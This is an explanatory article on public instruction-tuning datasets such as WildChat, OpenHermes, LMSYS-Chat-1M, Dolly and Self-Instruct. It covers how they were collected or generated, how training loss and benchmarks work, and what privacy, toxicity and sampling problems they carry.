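# Open instruction-tuning data pools: how OpenHermes, WildChat and others were built, and how their contents shape what models learn

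## What an instruction-tuning pool is and where the public ones came from

An instruction-tuning pool is a large collection of prompts, each with a response, from which developers choose examples to train a raw language model to act as an assistant. Real people using a chatbot for their own purposes wrote the prompts in some pools, and a language model wrote them in others. Researchers have published pools since 2021, largely because the companies behind the leading chatbots keep their own training examples private. A pool's contents affect what the finished model can do, how it writes and which requests it refuses, but researchers have found it hard to work out which parts of a pool cause which effects.

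### What instruction tuning changes

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Given a question, it produces text likely to follow that question on a page, which may not be an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it returned three more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it returned four multiple-choice options, as though the question had come from an exam. They had chosen the prompts to illustrate this behavior, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained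 in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, is further training of a base model on prompts paired with good responses. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested whether the instructions mattered or whether training on many tasks would have worked as well without them. They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both did substantially worse on new kinds of task than the version trained on plain-language instructions.

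OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training behind InstructGPT, the assistant that Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3, as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it took less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. Instruction tuning fits the probability of a response given an instruction, p(y | x). *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) trained models on responses alone, which can directly teach only p(y), the general look of a good response, and the models still followed instructions. This suggests that the base model already holds much of the link between a request and a suitable reply. If so, the same data should give very different results on different base models, and the evidence on base models from 2023 later in this section shows that it does.

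Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained four base models of nearly equal size on the same mixture, meaning the same sources in the same proportions. Average scores over six tests ranged from 22.2 for OPT, which had originally been trained on 180 billion tokens, to 45.7 for LLaMA-2, which had been trained on 2 trillion.

### One training record and its loss

A record is a short list of messages, each with a role. The system message, which many pools leave out, sets how the assistant should behave. The user message contains the request, and the assistant message contains the response the model should learn to imitate. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the public pools, gives a minimal record in which the user asks whether the moon or the sun is bigger and the assistant replies "The sun." If a system message before it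 asked for replies in the style of a pirate, a good response would have to be worded differently. A turn is one user message and the reply to it, and a conversation may have several turns.

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so software must first flatten the list of messages, following a rule called the chat template. In the common ChatML layout, which PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* documents, a start marker and the name of the role come before each message and an end marker comes after it. Other layouts use different markers, even among models that share a base. Hugging Face compares two descendants of Mistral-7B, one with markers on both sides of each user message and one with a role marker before every message. The wrong markers make such models drastically worse. When someone uses the finished model, the software also adds the marker that opens an assistant message. Without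 it, the model may continue the user's message, as the base model tended to do.

Training then adjusts the model to make the response more probable. Wang, Ivison and colleagues write the quantity to minimize, the loss, in essentially this form:

$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here t_j is the j-th token of the flattened record, p_θ is the probability the model gives it based on all earlier tokens, and m_j is 1 for response tokens and 0 for all others. The loss is therefore the negative log-probability of the response given the prompt. Suppose the response "The sun." is four tokens long, including the end marker, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Their product is 0.324, so the loss is about 1.13. If the model gave all four a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The loss includes the end marker so that the model learns to stop. In a longer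 conversation, the sum covers every reply, each conditional on everything before it.

So the prompt affects what the model learns only as context, and this loss doesn't train the model to write prompts. A long response also adds more terms to the sum than a short one. The all-or-nothing weights are a convention, though by far the most common one. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) tested alternatives by training 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens.

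### Where the public pools came from

The first public collections reused datasets that academics had built for language-processing research. Wei and colleagues took 62 of them and wrote ten templates for each by hand. Labeled film reviews, for example, became requests to judge whether a review was positive or negative. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a review. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, with about 5 million examples in all. They said the companies behind the major models had released so little data that nobody outside could study its role, a reason that recurs throughout this history.

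OpenAI's private set was small by comparison, with about 13,000 prompts for the supervised stage. Customers and hired labelers supplied the prompts, and the labelers wrote the responses. The mix of tasks also differed, with 45.6% of customers' prompts for generating text and only 3.5% for classification. The models did well on prompts like those they were trained on. When labelers judged answers to customers' prompts, they preferred InstructGPT to a supervised baseline 73.4% of the time, but preferred a GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN collection of Wei and colleagues to the same baseline only 29.8% of the time. On 119 unseen English academic tasks, however, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points, measured by word overlap with reference answers.

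In March 2023, Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) produced prompts closer to everyday requests for under $500. It started from 175 human-written examples and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write more, which gave 52,000 instructions with responses. Prompts written by a model are called synthetic prompts, and the model whose responses a new model learns to imitate is its teacher model. Alpaca's answers were short, like its teacher's. Later that month, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) used about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT sessions. The Vicuna team did not release the data, so other researchers worked from a reconstruction.

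OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing models, which ruled out commercial use of Alpaca. Databricks, a software company, avoided this restriction by asking its employees to write 15,000 questions and responses, which it released as a free dataset under the Dolly name. Its chief executive estimated the cost at millions of dollars, according to Nellis and Hu in *Databricks releases free data for training AI models for commercial use*. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar project that collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers. The money and labor these projects required, compared with Alpaca's $500, may help explain why so many later datasets relied on models to write the responses.

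Pools of a million examples arrived in 2024, OpenHermes 2.5 and WildChat among them. Thoroughly documented mixtures followed late that year, such as Hugging Face's SmolTalk and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) published its data, code and test suite together. It also reported that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on users' votes, had released the data from this stage of their training.

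Since 2025, many new pools have contained reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) names Sky-T1, s1K, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts as examples. Each record in these pools has a question, a trace and an answer. Trainers typically cut traces off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, while the average Alpaca response was 65 tokens long. Pools also contain more records than before. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) puts the Tülu 3 mixture at 939,000 records and NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron release, which it calls the largest open corpus of its kind, at more than 40 million.

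Newer projects are more selective about which prompts get reasoning traces. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model family, the developers had an early version without reasoning try each prompt in a checkable set eight times. They attached a trace only to prompts where all eight attempts failed. Some of those traces came from openly released datasets, so the public pools are still used to train new models.

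### OpenHermes 2.5 and WildChat

OpenHermes 2.5 is a pool of mostly synthetic data. A developer known as Teknium built it by merging existing sources into a single file of over a million examples, and used it to train the Open Hermes and Nous-Hermes models. When the file came out, Simon Willison noted in *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5* that these models had an excellent reputation and often ranked high on leaderboards.

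To build WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats published. They released 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages. Prompts collected from real use like this are known as user-log prompts. WildChat's average 296 tokens, compared with 20 in Alpaca, and in a sample of English conversations, about 62% of opening prompts asked for help with writing. Only the prompts come from people, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the responses.

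### The tests

Seven benchmarks come up again and again in work on these pools.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level | Share of multiple-choice questions right |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23 difficult tasks, mostly reasoning | Share of answers right |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math word problems | Share of final answers right |
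| HumanEval | Short programs written from a description | Share of problems where the code passes tests |
| IFEval | Explicit constraints, such as a length limit or a required format | Share of constraints met, by automatic check |
| MT-Bench | Two-turn conversations on writing, coding, math and other topics | Grade out of 10 from GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 open-ended instructions | How often GPT-4 prefers the answer to a reference model's |

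MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers, and such judges are biased toward certain kinds of answers. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that when GPT-4 was the judge, a model's win rate correlated strongly with the number of unique tokens in its answers.

### Why a raw comparison of two pools says little

The same study trained LLaMA 13B separately on each of twelve pools. Six of them appear below in order of response length, with average lengths in tokens and scores in percent.

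| Pool | Examples | Turns | Prompt length | Response length | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 100,000 | 1.0 | 356 | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 1.0 | 28 | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Dolly | 15,011 | 1.0 | 118 | 91 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 52,002 | 1.0 | 28 | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
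| OpenAssistant | 34,795 | 1.6 | 35 | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 168,864 | 3.2 | 71 | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |

Models trained on ShareGPT score 67 points higher on AlpacaEval than models trained on Flan V2, and slightly lower on MMLU. ShareGPT's prompts come from chatbot users, while Flan V2's come from academic tasks. ShareGPT's responses were written by chatbots and are more than eleven times as long. It also has more examples and more turns per conversation. Any of these differences could account for the gap, and the scores alone don't show which ones do.

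Comparing Alpaca with GPT4-Alpaca comes closer to a fair test, since they have the same number of examples and prompts of almost the same length, and differ mainly in that GPT-4 was used to help make the second. The AlpacaEval score rises from 21.9 with Alpaca to 63.1 with GPT4-Alpaca. But the responses also grow from 65 tokens to 162, and GPT-4 as judge tends to favor longer answers, so length may explain some of the gain. The GSM8K score also rises, from 9.5 to 16.5. That gain is harder to attribute to a judge's bias because the answers are either right or wrong, but it could come from GPT-4's better mathematics or from the extra room to show working.

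*OpenDataArena* (2025) removed some of the confusion by comparing more than 120 pools over more than 600 training runs, with the base model and training settings fixed so that only the data varied. This makes the ranking of whole pools much fairer, but two pools can still differ in every respect. To isolate one property, researchers need an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of the data and keeps the rest fixed. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed over 150 studies and reports and found the same problem in work on reasoning traces, where a gain credited to the training method may come from a change in the prompts or in the model that wrote the traces. They cite OpenThoughts as a project that ran such ablations, on the sources of its questions, how it mixed and filtered them, and the choice of teacher model.

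## Collecting prompts from people: WildChat and other chat logs

Researchers have collected prompts from people in several ways. Some have run a free chatbot and logged the conversations, as in WildChat. Others have gathered conversations that people had already posted online, or asked volunteers or employees to write prompts.

### From log entries to a dataset

Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, which hosts small web applications. One sent users' messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other to GPT-4, both through OpenAI's paid API. Users needed no account, but before typing anything they had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirm in a second message. The first million conversations date from April 2023 through April 2024.

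According to the Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers hosted the chatbots, GPT-4 sometimes called itself GPT-3 in these conversations when accessed through the API, though it named its version correctly on OpenAI's site. The institute suspects that the site adds a hidden system message. A model trained on WildChat's responses could learn to repeat the mistake.

The server recorded about 2.7 million single turns, which the researchers had to link into conversations. They could do this because a chat model keeps no memory between requests, so the software resends the whole conversation each time. If someone asks for a poem and then for a shorter one, the first log entry contains the request and the poem. The second contains both of those plus the new request and the shorter poem, so it must continue the first. The researchers also compared IP addresses and request headers, which show the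 browser and preferred language. They relaxed the address matching where necessary because some users' addresses changed mid-conversation.

Next they used Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio and their own rules to find and remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details from the text. They used each IP address to look up a country and state, then replaced the address with a hash, a code that is hard to turn back into the original. The same address always produces the same hash, so conversations from one household or office still share a label. *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), the documentation for a later release, recommends combining the hash with the browser details to link one user's conversations. Linking them helps researchers study how people's habits change, but it also means that one revealing message can identify the person behind all the others.

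The extra fields have made WildChat useful for more than training. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used the country field to select 37,845 conversations, and *Worth the Wait?* (2026) used the timestamps to study how reply speed affects whether people keep chatting.

The researchers withheld a small set of conversations from the public training data to build WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. They left in some conversations that began with an empty message, which the chat page allowed users to submit. The model responded to these messages as if the user had asked a question, and this accident led to Magpie, a method for generating prompts.

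### What people asked for

The first release contains just over a million conversations (the paper gives two slightly different totals) from 204,736 IP addresses. GPT-4 answered about 24% of them and GPT-3.5 the rest. Conversations average 2.5 turns, and 53% of turns are in English.

Writing requests make up about 62% of a 1,000-conversation sample of WildChat, but that figure counts conversations rather than users, and a fairly small group of heavy users produced most of the fiction. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label the tasks in two samples of English conversations. In a random sample, story generation was the most common task. In a sample limited to one conversation per hashed address, with identical openings removed, explanation was the most common, followed by information retrieval, code generation, text editing and story generation.

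Training on the whole release therefore gives those users' interests far more weight than a typical visitor's. Sampling one conversation per address would produce a noticeably different pool.

### What two toxicity classifiers disagreed about

Zhao and colleagues ran every turn through two classifiers, the open-source model Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation service. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of user turns. Both flagged 3.73%, or about 36% of the turns that either one flagged.

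Deleting every user turn that either classifier flags removes nearly three times as many turns as deleting only those that both flag. The first rule will probably remove more harmless fiction, while the second will leave in more abuse.

Even the stricter rule misses some harmful text. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reviewed another large set of chat logs and found many potentially harmful conversations that OpenAI's service had not flagged. To test classifiers, they hand-labeled 110 messages that an earlier version of the service had let through. A newer version scored 0.36 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. Choosing messages this way made the test harsh, but the results show that text the service doesn't flag can still be harmful.

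The best evidence on Detoxify comes from OpenAssistant, where human moderators had already decided which messages to delete. Kilcher and colleagues found that deleted messages scored higher than kept ones, but both scored low. Obscenity scores averaged 1.97% for deleted messages and 0.57% for the rest. They concluded that such scores alone aren't enough to decide what belongs in a dataset. Moderators also deleted messages for reasons unrelated to toxicity, such as factual errors or bad grammar, so the small gap is not entirely due to the classifier.

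The way WildChat attracted users may explain some of its toxic content. The Allen Institute for AI warns that anonymity might encourage conversations that people would avoid on a site that requires registration. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that people who expected to break OpenAI's rules could use WildChat to avoid having their own IP addresses banned. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses because nobody asked the users.

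### The 2025 release

The chatbots stayed online, and in August 2025 the project published a much larger collection, WildChat-4.8M, with conversations through the end of July. The researchers started with 4,804,190 conversations and deleted about 61,000 that OpenAI's service had flagged for sexual content involving minors, which left 4,743,336 in the full version.

| Model | Conversations | Share |
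|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,524,680 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 945,660 | 19.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 853,691 | 18.0% |
| GPT-4 | 268,167 | 5.7% |
| o1-preview | 61,525 | 1.3% |
| o1-mini | 61,396 | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28,217 | 0.6% |

GPT-3.5 answered about three quarters of the first release, so a model trained on the newer responses imitates much stronger models. The two o1 models reason before they answer, but OpenAI hid that reasoning from users, so these conversations contain only the final answers.

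Access to the full version requires approval. Applicants must explain in detail why they need toxic data, and the maintainers reject vague reasons such as "for research purposes." Anyone can download the public version, which leaves out every conversation in which either classifier flagged a message. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) analyzed the public version, and its counts imply a total of about 3.2 million conversations. The filter therefore removed roughly a third of the full version, whereas only a tenth of user turns were flagged in the first release. The share removed is higher partly because one flagged message, from the user or the model, removes the entire conversation. This makes long conversations more likely to be removed, and long fiction is probably affected most.

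The public version carries the ODC-By license, which allows any use, including commercial use, with credit to the source. As with Alpaca, OpenAI's models wrote every response, so OpenAI's terms on competing models are a separate consideration. Those terms ruled out commercial use of Alpaca.

### Scripts and power users

Much of the public release consists of repeated templates rather than ordinary conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson defined a template as an opening passage of 500 characters that appears in at least 100 conversations. Templates account for 39% of the dataset, and the ten most common ones for more than 15%. The most common, with 200,698 copies, has the model play a playful character in a group chat for an online game. Another has it write descriptions for the image generator Midjourney. Others have it check whether a text is a job advertisement or label terms in financial documents.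 People probably connected their own software to the chatbot and used it as an API that somebody else paid for.

Some of the templates are requests for training data. One is for examples of fast and slow thinking, with tags to mark each, and another, in Vietnamese, is for question-and-answer pairs with step-by-step explanations. A person presumably wrote each template, but the model's replies are much closer to Alpaca than to someone's everyday question, so user-log prompts are not cleanly separate from synthetic data.

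Nine of the ten biggest templates arrived in bursts after September 2024. The first release ends in April 2024, so it doesn't include most of this traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson limited their main analysis to conversations before September 2024 to avoid it.

The people who did chat were unusual as well. According to the Allen Institute for AI, a chatbot on Hugging Face mainly attracts developers and others connected to the IT sector. Hicke and Tomlinson were able to test this against logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot for the general public. They sampled about 12,000 Copilot users from 2024, treated each hashed address in WildChat as one user, and had GPT-4o mini label the subject of each conversation. The shares below are for people active on ten days or fewer.

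| Subject | WildChat | Bing Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Machine learning and AI | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Health and medicine | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| Home and car | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Food and drink | 0.9% | 2.6% |

WildChat tilts toward programming, as expected, but its excess of creative writing is larger. Hicke and Tomlinson compared its mix of subjects with Copilot's using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For WildChat as a whole, the divergence was 0.19 from Copilot's most active group and 0.28 from its least active. Even WildChat's occasional users resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its casual ones.

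Copilot belongs to a search engine, though, so it isn't a neutral standard. Simple factual lookups made up 62.4% of its conversations in the first days studied and 32.2% in WildChat's first days. A comparison with ChatGPT's own users might show a smaller gap. Hashed addresses are also a poor substitute for accounts, since one person can have several and an office can share one. Hicke and Tomlinson think this may blur the difference between light and heavy users within WildChat, but it can't explain why so few people there asked about cooking or travel. A developer who wants an assistant for the general public would have to get such prompts elsewhere.

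The mix of requests in WildChat also changed over time. Requests to generate text rose from 22.8% of conversations when collection began in spring 2023 to 55.3% by the end of August 2024. Prompts from different months could therefore train an assistant on quite different mixes of tasks.

### Personal details that remained

Presidio and the custom rules missed many personal details. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a commercial detector from Microsoft's Azure service on 5,000 of the cleaned conversations and found personal details in more than 70% of queries, mostly names of people and organizations.

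That figure overstates the danger. A name in a story may belong to an invented character, and an organization's name often identifies nobody. The detector also made mistakes, such as labeling bits of code as web addresses. None of the strings it marked as international bank account numbers were account numbers, but most were access keys for software services, which are also private. Email and street addresses were much rarer than names. When the researchers checked these by hand, almost all the labels were correct, and many of the details belonged to real people. They also found one real passport number.

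Personal details appeared even in tasks where they might seem unlikely, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People often pasted in a whole email or file to get help with it. One manager's message about a business negotiation included the names of the people involved, and one programmer's code included a full name and work address. The users had agreed to publication, but the other people named in their messages had not.

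GPT-4 also labeled almost 15% of the conversations as touching on a sensitive subject, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that a standard detector for names and numbers would not look for. Hand checks found these labels right 87% of the time on average. Deleting phone numbers does not protect someone who describes an illness or a divorce in enough detail for a friend to recognize them.

Mireshghallah and colleagues reported the examples to the maintainers before publishing, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that WildChat's creators took steps to remove the material. For the 2025 release, the creators also ran TruffleHog, a program that searches for passwords and access keys, and deleted the secrets it could verify. This addresses the keys that the Azure detector had mistaken for bank accounts, but not the sensitive stories.

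People can also ask for their data to be removed by writing to Yuntian Deng, one of the dataset's creators, with the code for each conversation or turn and a brief reason. Because the chatbots had no user accounts, people first have to search the dataset for their own conversations. Removal doesn't affect copies that others have already downloaded or models already trained on them.

### Other prompts that people wrote

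The dataset most similar to WildChat is LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations that Zheng and colleagues collected between April and August 2023. Their site let people chat with one of 25 models or compare two side by side. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use, without the second confirmation that WildChat required. The researchers tried to remove conversations containing personal information but deliberately kept unsafe ones, and OpenAI's Moderation service flagged about 5% of the dataset.

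Zheng and colleagues, who kept interest up by publishing leaderboards, describe most of this site's users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in them. Prompts designed to trip up a model are useful for testing but a poor guide to what people would ask at work. Like WildChat's later months, the logs also contain many near-identical entries, probably submitted by scripts. They may also include some questions from MMLU and MT-Bench.

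The responses are a bigger drawback, because almost half of them came from Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, which was far weaker than GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training Llama 2 7B on two subsets. With 45,000 conversations from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it scored 47.7 on MMLU and 6.03 on MT-Bench. With 39,000 conversations in which users had voted for an open model's answer, it scored 45.0 and 5.86. Vicuna-7B, trained on ShareGPT with eleven times as many tokens as the better subset, scored 49.8 and 6.17. They inferred that the prompts were about as good as ShareGPT's and that the open models' answers made the data worse. However, the two subsets also had different prompts and different amounts of text, so this evidence is suggestive at best. They proposed keeping the prompts and having a stronger model answer them again.

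The figures below are rounded from a table in which Zhao and colleagues compared the main collections. Lengths are in tokens per turn. Contributor counts are of IP addresses for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and of volunteers for OpenAssistant.

| Source | Conversations | Contributors | Turns | Prompt length | Response length | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1.04 million | 204,736 | 2.5 | 296 | 441 | 68 |
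| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | 210,479 | 2.0 | 70 | 216 | 65 |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | unknown | 3.5 | 94 | 348 | 41 |
| OpenAssistant | 46,283 | 13,500 | 2.3 | 33 | 212 | 11 |
| Dolly | 15,011 | unknown | 1.0 | 110 | 91 | 1 |

WildChat's prompts are on average four times as long as those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but a few very long ones raise the average (the standard deviation is about 1,600 tokens). The language counts depend heavily on the method. Zheng and colleagues counted 154 languages in their own dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and OpenAssistant's builders counted 35 in theirs, so WildChat's narrow lead in this column means little.

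ShareGPT's long conversations reflect how they were collected. People decided to post a ChatGPT conversation after finishing it, so they presumably chose ones that had gone well or were interesting. Mireshghallah and colleagues found much higher rates of explanation, information retrieval and coding in ShareGPT than in WildChat, and they attribute the difference to this selection. They also object that ShareGPT's collectors never obtained consent. Users had chosen to show a conversation to others but had not agreed to its use in a dataset. ShareChat, a newer collection, also consists of conversations that users chose to share, but it covers more chatbots. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 129,584 conversations in one version, of which 94,086 come from ChatGPT and the rest from Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude.

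The people who wrote Dolly's prompts didn't need the answers. Databricks asked its 5,000 employees to write them, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), and encouraged them with a contest, according to Search Engine Journal. The company specified seven kinds of task, including brainstorming, summarization and answering questions about a passage. This made the collection orderly, but the mix of tasks reflected the company's choices rather than users' needs. TensorFlow's catalog lists Dolly under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 3.0 license, which permits commercial use as long as people give credit and share any adapted version on the same terms.

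OpenAssistant's volunteers knew they were contributing to a public dataset, which was released under a permissive license. They were asked to write prompts that reflected real situations, but to avoid typos, messages without a clear request, repeats of earlier prompts, and requests the assistant would have to refuse. WildChat's real users sent many such messages, and they also switched language or topic partway through conversations. An assistant trained only on OpenAssistant's prompts would have little training on the kinds of messages users are likely to send it.

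The volunteers were also a narrow group. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and their median age was 26. A few very active volunteers wrote a large share of the messages, just as a few heavy users shaped WildChat. So many people wanted to write opening prompts that the site had to choose among the prompts by lottery. Of the 66,497 conversations begun, 52,159 never got past the first message, and only 10,968 reached their full planned size and finished moderation.

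Replying as the assistant was harder work, and some volunteers used ChatGPT to do it. The builders banned people they caught pasting in its answers and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model." They acknowledge that some ChatGPT text probably remains in the data.

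## Generating prompts with a model, and how they compare with human ones

Conversations collected from people contain personal details, abuse and scripted messages, and they cover only what those people asked. Developers can avoid some of these problems by having a language model write the prompts. The main methods differ in what they give the model to start from, and this affects which kinds of prompt it writes too often.

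### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own training data. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. Their software then repeated four steps.

1. Draw eight instructions from the collection, six by people and two by the model, and have GPT-3 continue the list with new ones.
2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task, such as deciding whether a tweet is political.
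3. Have GPT-3 write an input, if the task needs one, and then the output. For classification tasks, have it choose the label first and then write an input to match.
4. Discard faulty or repeated results and add the rest to the collection.

For classification tasks, generating the label before the input corrects a bias toward one label. When GPT-3 wrote the inputs first for a grammar-error detection task, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, so the data would have contained few errors.

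To find repeats, the software compares each new instruction with every existing one using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order:

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}(a,b)}{|a| + |b|}$$

LCS is the length of that shared sequence, and the denominator is the total number of words in both texts. "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the moon" share six of their seven words, so they score 12/14, or 0.86. The software rejects anything that scores 0.7 or more. "Compose some verses on the ocean" scores only 0.15 against the first prompt and gets through, even though the task is nearly the same. The filter is therefore much better at catching repeated wording than repeated ideas.

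The software also rejects instructions that mention images, pictures or graphs, since GPT-3 couldn't handle them. *SeRL* (2025) still uses the 0.7 threshold, with a longer list of banned words that includes "file," "map" and "write a program." A list like this also removes requests the model could have handled.

GPT-3 produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples to go with them. One researcher checked 200 examples by hand and found that the instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the output was acceptable in only 58%. All parts of the example were correct in 54%. Training GPT-3 on this flawed data still raised its ROUGE-L score on 119 unseen academic tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model.

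Self-Instruct tends to produce too many short tasks that resemble its seeds. The average instruction had 16 words and the average output 19. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, make up about 28% of the instructions in which a parser found a verb and object. Their share of all instructions is only 14%, but this makes the tasks look more varied than they are, because the parser found a verb and object in only about half of the instructions. People's ratings of the trained model also stopped improving much after 16,000 instructions, as one would expect if later instructions mostly repeated earlier ones.

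With Alpaca, Taori and colleagues at Stanford turned Self-Instruct into a cheap way to copy a stronger model. Wang and colleagues had used a base model to generate data for itself. The Stanford team instead generated data with a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, then trained a smaller model, LLaMA 7B, on that data.

### Evol-Instruct

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which has a model rewrite existing prompts. The researchers wanted harder prompts than people usually write. When they had ChatGPT rate the difficulty of ShareGPT's prompts, it rated most of them easy or moderate.

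The researchers started with Alpaca's 52,000 prompts and ran four rounds of rewriting with ChatGPT. In each round, they applied one of six randomly chosen instructions to each prompt. Five told ChatGPT to make the prompt harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general ideas with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding material such as code or a table. The sixth asked for a new prompt on a rarer subject in the same field. One example they gave ChatGPT to imitate turns the phrase "Shell scp file" into a question from someone who can reach a server only through port 80, including the command they tried and the error message it returned. Most of the rewriting instructions allowed only 10 to 20 extra words per round, to keep the increase gradual.

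The software rejects a new prompt if ChatGPT classifies it as equivalent to the old one, or if it contains leftover phrases such as "rewritten prompt." It also rejects prompts that get an empty reply or a short one containing "sorry." The old prompt then returns to the collection to be tried again in the next round. The final set had about 250,000 prompts, including the originals.

This method produces too many demanding prompts with layers of added conditions. Because five of the six treatments increase difficulty, a prompt that passes every round goes through an average of 3.3 difficulty increases, and ChatGPT's difficulty ratings rose with each round. The rule about "sorry" probably also removes requests that an assistant ought to decline, along with those it can't answer, so the data contains few examples of a polite refusal.

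The methods for making prompts harder also don't suit every subject. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of asking for a more efficient algorithm, which makes sense for a programming task but not for a casual chat. It instead has the model list ways to make a particular prompt harder, plan the changes, rewrite the prompt and then check the result.

There is reasonable evidence that the harder prompts helped. The WizardLM researchers replaced Alpaca's original responses with ones from ChatGPT, so that the same teacher model answered both sets of prompts. With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on evolved prompts scored 6.2 points higher than the one trained on Alpaca's. But it also had more training examples (70,000 versus 52,000), and the researchers had built the 218-prompt test themselves to include more difficult requests than earlier tests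 did.

### Role-play and personas

In CAMEL, two models talk to each other. According to *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), a person gives each model a role suited to a task. To build an app, one might play a shopkeeper and the other a programmer. Another model can make the task more specific, for example by turning "build an app" into "build an app that warns when stock runs low." The shopkeeper then gives instructions and the programmer carries them out until they finish the task. This produces conversations with many turns, whereas Self-Instruct produces single exchanges.

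The models don't always stay in their roles. The one playing the user should label its messages "Instruction:" and the one playing the assistant should label its replies "Solution:". *Under the Surface* (2024) uses these labels to find faults. If the user's message contains only the assistant's label, or the reverse, the two have swapped roles. A message with neither label counts as an interruption, and is often an apology or empty praise. The labels don't reveal digressions, so the researchers relied mainly on GPT-4 to find them. Each fault could harm a model trained on it. A conversation with swapped roles would teach an assistant to give its user orders, and a string of mutual compliments would teach it to keep talking after the work is done.

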